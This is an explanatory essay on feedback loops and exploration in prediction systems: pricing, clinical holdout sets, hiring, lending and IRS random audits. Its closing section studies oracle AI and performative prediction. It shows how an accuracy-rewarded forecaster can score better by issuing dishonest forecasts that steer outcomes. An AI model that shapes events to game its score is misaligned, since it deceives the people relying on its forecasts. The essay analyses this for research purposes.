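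Developers could also filter out generated text, much as the urn's repair discards some of what officers found. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists watermarks, hidden marks that identify a model's output, as one way to do this. This filter misses unmarked text, and much of the web's generated text looks just like human writing. Paying people to write or label new material doesn't guarantee that the material is independent of models either. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* cites evidence that AI-generated text has already turned up in annotations that researchers paid crowdworkers to produce.

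## What does deliberate randomisation cost, and who pays?

An operator can get evidence that doesn't depend on its model by deciding some cases at random. When the Spanish lender Monedo approved 1,967 loan applications at random, it had roughly 530 more bad loans than it would have had from the same number of loans approved the usual way. Monedo lost the money, and the borrowers who defaulted were presumably left with debts and damaged credit records.

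Researchers describe the choice as one between exploitation, doing what looks best under the current model, and exploration, trying something else to find out whether the model is wrong. They measure losses as regret, the difference between what the operator achieved and what it would have achieved by making the best choice every time. Regret includes losses from experiments that turn out badly and from mistakes that continue because nobody experimented, so an operator that never experiments can have the most regret.

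### How a seller gets stuck at the wrong price

Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, study a seller who knows that average demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, but doesn't know which line. Over T sales periods, the seller's regret is

Regret(T) = T × r* − expected revenue over the T periods

where r* is the expected revenue per period at the best price.

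In one of their simulations, average demand at price p is 1.1 − 0.5p. Revenue is price times demand, so the best price is 1.10, which brings in 0.605 per period. The seller has charged 1 for a long time and knows that average demand at that price is 0.6, but it doesn't know how demand would respond to other prices.

Suppose the seller concludes from a few unrepresentative sales at other prices that demand is 1.2 − 0.6p. If that were right, the best price would be 1. The seller charges 1, expects an average demand of 0.6, and gets it. The true line and the mistaken one cross at that price, so more sales there can't reveal the error. The seller therefore keeps charging 1 and loses 0.005 every period, less than 1 percent of its revenue.

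This is called incomplete learning. In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) study the simplest version, in which the seller knows that one of two demand lines is correct. According to Keskin and Zeevi's summary of that research, a seller who always charges the apparently best price has a positive probability of ending up at the right price and a positive probability of ending up at the price where the two lines cross. They also cite a consulting firm's report that pricing executives usually don't experiment, and note that banks often leave an interest rate unchanged for long periods.

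A stuck seller's regret grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret of a seller who tests a different price on, say, every tenth customer forever, because the tests keep losing revenue. Good policies test less and less often. Keskin and Zeevi prove that if the seller starts out knowing nothing about the demand line, no policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T, and that some policies come within a factor of log T of this limit. If the seller already knows average demand at one price, and that price isn't the best one, the limit falls to log T.

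| Situation | Regret grows like | Increase when T rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck at a wrong price | T | 100 times |
| Best possible, demand line unknown | √T | 10 times |
| Best possible, demand known at one price | log T | 1.5 times |

A rough argument explains the square root. The seller learns more from a test price further from the usual one but also loses more revenue, and both effects grow with the square of the distance. Let J be the total of these squared distances. Leaving out constants, the tests cost about J, and the remaining error costs about 1/J in every period. Over T periods the total is J + T/J, which is smallest when J = √T. A seller who already knows demand at one price does better because every sale at any other price, including the best one, adds information at no extra cost.

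One policy that works is to pick two test prices, charge each of them about √t times in the first t periods, and otherwise charge whatever price looks best. Over a million periods, that means testing each price about 1,000 times, so the two together take up 0.2 percent of periods. This schedule assumes that demand doesn't change. If demand changes, old test results go out of date and the seller has to keep testing.

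Regret is a total, so it doesn't show who bears the loss. In this example the seller bears most of it, though a customer who happens to get a high test price also loses a little. In medicine, participants in an experiment can lose much more.

### Why updating a successful risk score makes it worse

Doctors use risk scores to decide which patients need preventive treatment. If the treatment works, fewer high-risk patients fall ill, and the next model gives similar patients lower risk scores. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare this to flu vaccination. A high estimated risk leads to widespread vaccination, flu becomes rare, and someone who looks only at the new figures concludes that people no longer need the vaccine.

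Their other example is a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. According to the model, a certain drug raises the risk, so doctors take patients off it. If analysts then fit a new model to the patients' original prescriptions and later admissions, the drug looks safer than it is.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with it. Suppose doctors treat in proportion to the score, so that each percentage point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by two-thirds of a point. A score of 50 percent then brings the actual risk down to about 17 percent. The updated score is therefore 17 percent, so doctors treat less and the risk rises to 39 percent. With further updates, the score swings by smaller amounts and settles at 30 percent, which leaves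 patients with less treatment than a 50 percent risk warrants.

Liley and colleagues prove that if doctors respond strongly enough to the scores, the scores never settle and end up alternating between two values, as the forecasts of 1 and 0 did in the earlier retraining example.

A holdout group avoids the problem. It is a random selection of patients for whom nobody calculates a score, so their doctors treat them as they would have before the score existed. Analysts fit the next model to these patients only. Because the held-out patients still get care, the new model estimates risk under ordinary treatment rather than risk without treatment.

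A hospital can't avoid randomising by using patients who had a score but went untreated, because their doctors presumably had reasons for not treating them. It could instead record every treatment and model its effect, but few health systems record enough detail to show which treatments the score prompted.

### How large a holdout group should be

If the holdout group is too small, the next model will be inaccurate for everyone. If it is too large, many people go without a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

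total cost = k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

N is the number of people, and n is the number held out. The cost per person is k₁ for those held out and k₂(n) for everyone else. This second cost falls as n grows because the model has more data.

As a simplified example, take 100,000 people, a cost of 1 for each person held out, and a cost of 10/n for each of the others:

| People held out | Cost to them | Cost to everyone else | Total |
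|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9,990 | 10,090 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,990 | 2,490 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 1,990 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 490 | 2,490 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 190 | 5,190 |

The total is n + 1,000,000/n − 10, which is lowest at n = 1,000. It's safer to hold out too many people than too few. Holding out 900 too many raises the total by about 430, while holding out 900 too few raises it by 8,100.

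With these costs, the best holdout size for a population of N is √(10N), so it grows with the square root of the population, like the seller's tests. A population of a million would need a holdout of about 3,160, or 0.3 percent, compared with 1 percent for a population of 100,000. Large operators can therefore learn at a much lower cost per person, but the cost to each held-out person doesn't fall. With 100,000 people, each person in the best-sized holdout bears a cost of 1 and everyone else bears 0.01.

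Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply their method to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin makes it less likely but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors use a score to decide who should take it. The researchers imagine a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year that updates its score every five years, or after about 400,000 pregnancies. They measure harm as the number of pre-eclampsia cases. One estimation method gives a best holdout size of 10,271 women (90 percent confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), and another gives 13,313. The expected totals are almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164 cases, so the exact size hardly matters.

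The paper doesn't report how many extra cases would occur among the held-out women, but its figures imply roughly 17 to 32 in a group of 10,271. The range is wide because the paper gives two values for the risk without the score, 22 and 23.5 cases per 1,000 women. The text also says aspirin lowers the risk by 37 percent, while the formula uses 63 percent. The researchers used synthetic data because they didn't have the original patient data, so the example illustrates the method and shouldn't guide a real clinic.

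They also prove, more generally, that the avoidable cost grows like N^(2/3) with a well-chosen holdout and frequent enough updates, but at least in proportion to N if the operator never updates the score or updates it on patients whom the score has already affected. The proof assumes that the true risks keep changing, that the model's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, and that a more accurate score leads to better outcomes. If the true risks don't change, a good score doesn't need updating, so the operator doesn't need a holdout for that purpose.

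### Exploring in hiring and lending

Exploration doesn't have to be random. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) test an algorithm that selects job applicants it has little data on. They use 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. Recruiters there interviewed about 5 percent of applicants, and about a tenth of those interviews led to a hire.

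Li and colleagues compare the recruiters with two algorithms. One ranks applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other adds a bonus to each prediction for its uncertainty. In an invented example, applicant A has a predicted chance of 20 percent, give or take 2 points, and applicant B has 16 percent, give or take 8. The first algorithm picks A. The second picks B, because the bonus raises A to 22 and B to 24. As the second algorithm gets data on more applicants like B, the uncertainty shrinks and so does the bonus.

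The researchers trained both algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, then let them choose from later applicants and updated them along the way:

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of all applicants. The exploring algorithm led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary one. Both algorithms did far better than the recruiters, so even with exploration, the company could have hired many more people per interview than it did.

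These are estimates from old records, because the company never used either algorithm. Li and colleagues don't know how the applicants recruiters turned down would have done in an interview, so they infer it from similar applicants who got one. For the same reason, the exploring algorithm could learn only from applicants the recruiters had also chosen, which seriously limits a test of exploration. They also measure success by the company's own decision to hire. If its interviewers underrate some applicants, both algorithms will learn to do the same.

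Exploring hurts some applicants as well as the company. The number of interviews is fixed, so interviewing an applicant whose prediction is uncertain takes an interview away from somebody with a better prediction.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues argue in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) for making some lending decisions by chance. In their model a loan earns 1 − c if the borrower repays and loses c otherwise, so lending is worthwhile when the chance of repayment is above c. They prove that if a lender starts with a fixed cut-off that excludes some good borrowers, a new cut-off that fits the resulting records as well as possible can still exclude the same people. They recommend policies that give every kind of applicant some chance of a loan.

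Approving applicants at random can cost much less than the lender expects. Suppose c is 0.8 and the model gives a group of applicants a 60 percent chance of repaying. The lender expects to lose 0.2 on each test loan. If the group's true repayment rate is 90 percent, the lender earns 0.1 per loan on average instead. A lender can reduce the cost by approving applicants just below the cut-off more often than those far below it. But it then learns more slowly about the people it rates worst, and those may be the people it is most wrong about.

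### Cheaper substitutes

Researchers can sometimes learn without running an experiment because chance has already decided part of the outcome. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose that a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants before trial and 12 of them offend, while a lenient judge releases 80 and 20 of them offend. The lenient judge releases 20 more people and eight more offend, so the offending rate among those extra 20 is 40 percent.

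This calculation needs three assumptions:

- Chance decides which judge gets which case.
- The choice of judge affects offending only through the decision to release. A lenient judge who also imposed looser conditions would break this assumption.
- The lenient judge releases everyone whom the strict one would have released.

Li and colleagues could use the same method to check their hiring results because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Among the 54 recruiters who had assessed more than 50 applications, one at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50 percent more applicants than one at the 25th. Leniency was unrelated to the applicants' race, sex and qualifications, as expected under random assignment. Applicants who got past strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those who got past lenient ones. This suggests the recruiters weren't spotting talent the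 data didn't show, which makes the researchers' main estimates more believable.

The method provides no evidence about people whom even the most lenient decision-maker would refuse. It also depends on decision-makers disagreeing, so it stops working if every judge or loan officer follows the same model.

Operators can also introduce a model in stages, in random order. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, mention a trial of this kind in which general practices in Wales received a model for predicting emergency admissions. Researchers compare the clinics that have the model with those still waiting for it. A staggered roll-out is often easier to accept than a permanent holdout because every clinic eventually gets the model.

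In a staggered roll-out, the comparison must adjust for changes over time, because more clinics have the model in later months. It also assumes that clinics still waiting for the model don't change their behaviour in advance, and that the effects appear before the last clinic joins, since no comparison group remains after that. The roll-out can therefore show whether a model helps at first, but it can't provide data unaffected by the model for updates years later.

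A trial can instead assign whole clinics to use the model or go without it. All patients at a clinic then get the same standard of care, and doctors are less likely to apply what they learn from some patients' scores to patients without scores. The design assumes that there are enough clinics for the two groups to be similar and that few patients switch between them. It also needs more patients, because those at the same clinic tend to be similar. A standard formula multiplies the sample size needed to estimate an average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ measures their similarity. With 200 patients per clinic and a ρ of 0.02, the trial needs about five times as many patients.

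Asking for volunteers seems fairer, but volunteers differ from other people. Chislett and colleagues warn that a model trained on volunteers may work badly for groups who rarely come forward.

### When is it acceptable to leave people out?

The main objection to holdouts in medicine is that they use some patients for the benefit of others. A doctor who could obtain a useful score for a patient normally has a duty to consider it. The held-out patients bear the risk of going without a score, while later patients benefit from the improved one. Minimising the total harm doesn't answer this objection, because the total can fall even if a few people are seriously harmed.

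Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that every option harms someone. Without a holdout, the whole population eventually gets an inaccurate score, so they argue that refusing to use one can be the unethical choice. They accept that this argument fails where it would be intolerable for even one person to go without a score. In their formula, k₁ is then infinite, and the operator has to accept a worse model. The case for holdouts in medicine comes largely from one group of researchers. Louis Aslett and James Liley co-wrote all three papers discussed here, although the ethics paper is much more cautious than the mathematical one.

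Another defence of randomisation is that a hospital using an untested model for all its patients is also running an experiment, but without a comparison group to show whether the model does harm. When a trial withholds a harmful model from some patients, the harm falls on the others. In the radiotherapy example, withholding the model from a random half of the patients with fast-growing tumours would have protected that half during the trial and revealed the mistake, to the benefit of everyone else.

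This defence is strongest before anyone knows whether a model helps. Doctors call this uncertainty equipoise, and it is the usual justification for randomised trials. Chislett and colleagues point out that it normally ends once a trial has shown that the score works. After that, a holdout denies some patients a score known to help, and its defenders have to justify it by the benefit to later patients. But trial evidence can go out of date, and if treatments and patients have changed a lot since the trial, doctors may again have good reason to doubt whether the score helps.

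The severity of the possible harm also matters. Chislett and colleagues contrast two models. SPARRA, a Scottish score, estimates each patient's risk of an emergency admission over the next year. General practitioners see it monthly and combine it with much else they know, so a patient without a score probably loses little, and a holdout may be defensible. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, which can kill quickly. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout there a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent, because the patients are too ill to consent freely and a missed warning could be fatal.

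In their argument about sepsis, they assume that the alert helps. If a hospital hasn't established that it does, it has a good reason to introduce the alert ward by ward in random order and compare the results. Once it has clear evidence of benefit, I expect few doctors would defend switching the alert off for some patients just to collect cleaner data.

Consent is another difficulty. Chislett and colleagues note that doctors in the UK don't need a patient's consent to use a risk score, and that the law doesn't always require consent to train a model on health records. Withholding a score is different, because the patient may reasonably expect the doctor to use every available tool. Asking permission would respect that expectation but bias the sample, because it would include only volunteers. Withholding scores without telling patients avoids this bias, but it could damage trust in the health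 service if they found out.

Outside medicine, the balance of benefit and burden depends on what is randomised. A randomly granted interview usually benefits the applicant, while the employer bears much of the burden. A random loan helps a borrower who can repay it and may harm one who can't. Random police patrols and tax audits burden people whom nobody suspects, mostly for the benefit of others.

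Avoiding randomisation also harms some people more than others. If a bank's model underrates young people with no credit history, its mistake harms them every year. An operator that draws a new random group for each test at least doesn't keep choosing the same people.

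## What have random tax audits shown?

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, has audited some randomly chosen returns, on and off, since the 1960s. For tax year 2014, it chose about half a percent of individual returns for ordinary audits, mostly because something about them looked wrong. The IRS couldn't tell from those audits whether the other 99.5 percent were correct.

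### Two kinds of audit

The IRS selects returns for its ordinary audits, called operational audits, using rules, risk scores and examiners' judgement. It keeps the details secret so that taxpayers can't avoid selection. Most of these audits take place by post and cover only a few items on the return. Research audits, part of the National Research Program, check nearly every line. They made up about 2 percent of all audits for 2014, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

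The research program uses a stratified random sample. The IRS sorts returns into groups by features such as income and credits claimed, then picks returns at random from each group. Suppose one group has a million returns and another has 10,000, and the IRS audits 1,000 from each. Each audited return stands for 1,000 returns in the large group and 10 in the small one. By weighting the results this way, the IRS can examine rare kinds of taxpayer closely and still estimate totals for everyone.

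The IRS also uses the results to choose operational audits. It fits one of its main risk formulas to research audits only, according to Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. Unlike the bank's model, that formula is therefore fitted to returns it did not select.

The last round of an earlier version of the program covered returns for 1988. The IRS dropped the next round in 1995 after critics objected to the cost and the burden on taxpayers. The National Research Program replaced the earlier version in 2001, beginning with about 46,000 returns and producing the first study of compliance since 1988, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*.

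The critics' concern about the burden was reasonable. When Henderson and colleagues simulated random selection using research data for 2006 to 2014, 53 percent of audits changed the tax by less than $200. At roughly 14,000 research audits a year, about 7,500 people a year would go through a line-by-line examination that found almost nothing.

### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often

Elzayn and colleagues combined about 148 million returns for 2014, the 780,627 operational audits of those returns, and 71,878 research audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from names and neighbourhood.

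They then measured the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first counts a taxpayer with a 70 percent probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one, which tends to understate the gap because it mixes the two groups. The second fits a straight line to audit rates across the probabilities and compares its values at 0 and 100 percent, which tends to overstate the gap in these data. Voter records from North Carolina, which include race, supported treating the two results as lower and upper limits. On these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers.

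Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers with low and moderate incomes. The credit is refundable, so it can pay out more than a person owes in tax. On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00 percent of Black claimants and 1.04 percent of other claimants.

Perhaps Black claimants understated their taxes by more. Operational audits can't test this, because nobody knows what the unaudited claimants owed, but the random sample can. For any group of taxpayers and any level of under-reporting,

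audit rate at that level = group's audit rate × share of its audited returns at that level ÷ share of all its returns at that level

Estimating the share of all a group's returns that understate tax by a certain amount requires the random sample. That share is needed to calculate the group's audit rate at that level of under-reporting. For example, suppose the IRS audits 3 percent of a group's returns (these numbers are invented). If 20 percent of the audited returns understate tax by that amount, but only 10 percent of all the group's returns do, the audit rate at that level is 6 percent. Elzayn and colleagues found that Black claimants had the higher audit rate at every level of under-reporting.

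The researchers then treated the research sample as a miniature population in which they knew the right answers. They ranked its EITC returns by different rules, selected the top 1.45 percent each time to match the real audit rate, and looked at who was in the selection:

| Rule for choosing EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
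| Most overclaimed credits, as predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Most overclaimed credits, in truth | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Most unreported tax of any kind, as predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Most unreported tax of any kind, in truth | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rows marked "in truth" show the results for a perfect model. One built to find overclaimed credits would still select Black claimants for audit at nearly twice the rate of others, while one built to find unreported tax would select them at less than half the rate. That difference comes entirely from the choice of what to look for. The IRS keeps its selection methods secret, but public documents describe the main EITC program as a search for people who don't qualify for credits, and the program's results resemble those of the simulated search for overclaimed credits.

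Prediction errors also widen the simulated gap for overclaimed credits, from 1.08 percentage points to 1.75, compared with 1.96 in reality. One possible source of these errors is the birth records that the IRS uses to check whether a child belongs on a return, which more often lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers. But if the IRS fixed every prediction error and kept the same objective, more than half the gap would remain, even though its model would pass any test of accuracy.

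The objective matters because people make different kinds of mistakes. About 27 percent of Black claimants wrongly claimed a dependent, usually a child, compared with 16 percent of others. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, since the rules can bar people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. The cost of these errors is limited because the EITC paid at most $6,143 in 2014. Unreported business income has no such limit, and the claimants who hid the most of it were disproportionately non-Black.

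Businesses are harder to audit. An EITC audit cost the IRS about $370 if the return had substantial business income and $23 if it didn't, so switching to total unreported tax would raise the cost of these audits roughly tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra tax found would far exceed the added cost. The IRS might still have to conduct fewer audits at first, because it has a limited number of trained examiners.

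This kind of simulation works because a new audit rule can't alter returns that people have already filed. It doesn't account for the possibility that, over several years, taxpayers might learn what the IRS looks for and adjust how they file.

### What the IRS did next, and whether there is a loop

In a letter to the Senate, the IRS (2023) said that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings and that it had begun changing how it selected EITC returns. The Treasury's tax inspectorate, TIGTA, reports in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the IRS cut the number of EITC audits, introduced a new scoring model, and began a trial of mail audits aimed at business expenses. Evidence from outside the selection model therefore led the IRS to change its practice. It is not known whether the gap has shrunk. TIGTA found that the IRS had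 set no measurable goals for reducing it and was waiting for most audits to close before reporting results.

Elzayn and colleagues found similar gaps for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018. A runaway loop should have made the gap grow, so the study doesn't show one. The results don't rule out a loop that had already settled, which would also keep the gap steady.

*Tax Enforcement* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, identifies a place where a self-confirming feedback loop could form. The IRS tracks the "no-change rate", the share of audits that find no extra tax, and treats a low rate as a sign that it is auditing the right people. But if someone doesn't answer its letters, the IRS disallows the claim and counts the audit as a change, which lowers the rate.

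Suppose that the IRS sends 100 letters to each of two groups:

| | No reply | Error confirmed | Return correct | No-change rate | Rate among those who replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 10 | 30 | 30% | 75% |
| Group B | 10 | 50 | 40 | 40% | 44% |

By the IRS's measure, group A looks like the better target, although most of the people in it who replied had done nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, but IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. The division that audits these credits uses past results to plan new audits, so GAO warns that it could select people who don't answer letters instead of people who owe tax. This is plausible, but GAO didn't measure the effect. The IRS agreed to also calculate the rate without the people who didn't reply.

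*Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that face-to-face audits generally improve later reporting, but that mail audits sometimes make it worse. If mail audits had that effect on EITC claimants, auditing them heavily by mail could help create the errors that seem to justify the audits.

### Raising revenue and measuring it at the same time

Running two separate sets of audits is wasteful if one set can do both jobs. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, designed a method called Adaptive Bin Sampling for this purpose:

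1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method groups returns with similar predictions into bins.
3. It draws a bin by chance, favouring those with high predictions, and then draws a return at random from that bin. It repeats this until it has used up the audit budget.
4. After the audits, it divides each result by the chance that the return had of selection, the same correction that the police patrol example used.

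Suppose that 9,000 returns look safe and 1,000 look risky, and the IRS audits 200 of the safe ones and 400 of the risky ones. It finds an average of $200 on the safe returns and $5,000 on the risky ones. The plain average over the 600 audits is $3,400, far above the corrected average of $680 for all 10,000 returns.

The researchers tested the method on research audits from 2006 to 2014, allowing 600 audits a year from a pool of more than 10,000 returns. They chose all the audits in the first two years at random, because real audit results take about a year to arrive.

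| How the method chose returns | Extra tax found | Bias in the estimated average | Spread of the estimate | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a random tenth, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same, estimate from the random tenth alone | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
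| Adaptive bins, more weight on revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, more weight on the estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

"Spread" is the standard deviation across 20 repeated runs. Random selection had much lower revenue, and the other differences in revenue are within the margin of error.

Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions worked well for revenue, even without deliberate exploration. Henderson and colleagues think this is because tax returns vary so much, and the model makes enough mistakes, that it selects many ordinary returns anyway. But this method's population estimate was off by about 16 percent, and the spread was small, so repeated runs would give similar wrong estimates. The adaptive bins nearly eliminated the bias at little cost in revenue. Their estimates were much noisier, though, and an estimate that is typically off by a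 quarter isn't much use for policy. With 14,000 audits instead of 600, that error would fall to about 5 percent by the usual square-root rule.

Taxpayers in the simulation don't react to the audits, so it can't show how the method would affect evasion. Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was using results from this line of research to select audits.

### What examiners miss

Random selection ensures that the sample represents all taxpayers, but examiners can still miss errors. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reviews how the IRS estimates the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. For 2014 to 2016, research audits suggested that individuals under-reported $145 billion in income tax a year. The IRS raised this estimate to $278 billion to account for errors that examiners had missed.

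The adjustment compares examiners with one another. To simplify, suppose the best examiner finds $3,000 per return and the average examiner finds $1,500 on similar returns. The IRS would then double the average examiner's result. It adjusts different kinds of income separately. The adjustment raised the estimate for people who run their own businesses from $34 billion to $80 billion.

The adjustment is too small if every examiner misses the same kind of evasion, since the best examiner misses it too, and too large if an examiner finds a lot by wrongly rejecting legitimate claims. GAO reports that the IRS had not investigated why examiners miss so much, and that IRS officials didn't know whether the adjustment was too high or too low. The officials also said they can't check by auditing the same taxpayer twice. In a pilot study of people with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy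 taxpayers identified different potential problems than the regular research examiners did, a difference that more random audits by the same examiners wouldn't have revealed.

The weakness probably matters less for the study of racial disparities, since Elzayn and colleagues note that the known inaccuracies are concentrated among people with high incomes.

### Letting a model choose the research sample

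The research sample has shrunk a great deal, and the IRS now uses machine learning to help choose it. GAO gives the approximate numbers:

| Tax year | Research audits | How the IRS chose them |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | Random within groups |
| 2007–2014 | 12,500–14,200 a year | Random within groups |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Reduced sample, limited to cases needed to estimate improper payments |
| 2018 | 4,000 | Random within groups |
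| 2019 | 8,000 | Half by the old method, half with AI |
| 2020 | 1,500 | AI Sample 1 only |
| 2021 | 4,000 | AI Sample 1 (1,500) and AI Sample 2 (2,500) |

A model can help choose a random sample without biasing the estimates, as long as every return has a known chance of selection above zero. AI Sample 1 appears to meet this condition. The model sorts returns into subgroups by how much they might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of error, and the IRS then draws at random from each subgroup. If the model sorts them badly, the estimates would be noisier but still unbiased, because the IRS can work out each return's chance of selection from the size of its subgroup.

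AI Sample 2 is more doubtful because it comes from the remaining returns and favours those with a high predicted tax change. If the IRS selects only the returns with the highest scores, those with low scores have no chance of selection and no weighting can represent them. If it selects returns at random and records each one's probability of selection, it could correct the results in the way Henderson and colleagues propose. An estimate based only on AI Sample 1 would have about three times the random error of one based on 14,000 returns.

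GAO reports that the IRS is exploring ways to fill gaps in its small research samples with data from operational audits. But the research sample is meant to check, among other things, the rules and scores used to choose those audits. Combining the two safely would require knowing each return's chance of an operational audit, and under a fixed rule that chance may be zero.

The old sample included more than 2,500 EITC returns a year, and the new one has fewer than 500. Five years of the new data would put about 36 returns in the top 1.45 percent of claimants, compared with about 180 in the old data, ignoring the sampling weights. A repeat of the disparity study would therefore have too few returns for a reliable comparison by race.

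The IRS stopped using the old method after 2019, before evaluating the new one. Officials told GAO they would judge the new samples partly by their no-change rates and the average extra tax found. Those measures suit operational audits better, because a research sample has to include people who reported everything correctly to show how common they are.

GAO also found in 2024 that the documentation was too incomplete for an analyst to run the models independently. According to GAO's update, the IRS had completed most of the missing documents by August 2025, but its work on a process for validating the models had been on hold since at least May because of competing priorities.

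### The programme in 2026

In 2025, the IRS's research division lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, about a tenth of the division's staff, and a hiring freeze prevented it from replacing them, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials warned that fewer enforcement staff would mean fewer audits, and therefore too little data to train new models or retrain old ones when tax law changes. Tax Policy Center (2026) reports that by October 2025 the whole IRS workforce had shrunk to its size before Congress voted the agency tens of billions of dollars in 2022. The tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, citing an official report, reports that new audits of individuals fell 30 percent between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years.

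The estimates are also out of date. In October 2024, the IRS (2024) projected a tax gap of $696 billion for 2022 and described voluntary compliance as steady. But the projection applies results from audits of 2014 to 2016 returns to newer filings, so the steadiness is largely an assumption. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, reports that an update due in autumn 2025 was still late in mid-2026. Johnson set up the IRS's current research programme and says it is still in force, but the agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned the usefulness of the estimates and begun a review of the data and methods. Without newer audit results, the IRS can't tell whether the staff cuts and the 2025 changes to tax law have affected how much people pay.

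## Can a forecaster be rewarded so that it gains nothing by influencing the outcome?

Most feedback loops in lending and policing arise by accident. The lender stuck at a 20 percent default rate did not choose its forecast to influence borrowers. But a system trained to be as accurate as possible might choose forecasts for their influence, because if its forecasts affect events, it can improve its score by making those events easier to predict.

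AI safety researchers have studied this problem because of a proposal called oracle AI, in which a highly capable system only answers questions. But if people act on the answers, the system can still influence the world through them.

### Why rewarding accuracy isn't enough

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster its best expected score for reporting its true belief, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Squared error is a common example. If an event has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is

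(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the forecaster's inaccuracy. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when p is one half. A forecaster with no influence can reduce only the first term, by reporting f = p. If p depends on f, the forecaster can reduce the second term too.

A forecast is self-consistent if it comes true once people have acted on it. For the earlier borrowers, whose default rate was 0.2 + 0.6f, the only self-consistent forecast is 50 percent.

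| Forecast | Resulting probability | Error from inaccuracy | Error from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the highest error of any forecast. Weaker influence also distorts forecasts. If the event's probability is 0.1 + 0.2f, where f is the forecast, the self-consistent forecast is 12.5 percent, with an error of about 0.109. A forecast of zero has an error of 0.100, so the best-scoring forecaster would call the event impossible even though it happens one time in ten.

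Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that changing the scoring rule doesn't generally remove the incentive to influence the outcome. For every strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores better. If the world's response to forecasts is smooth but otherwise random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

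They also limit how large the distortion can be. With squared-error scoring, two possible outcomes and a probability that responds linearly to the forecast with slope α, the forecast can differ from the resulting probability by at most α/2. If α is below 1, the forecast can differ from the self-consistent forecast by at most α/(2(1 − α)). For a slope of 0.2, these limits are 10 and 12.5 percentage points, and the forecast of zero in the example above reaches both.

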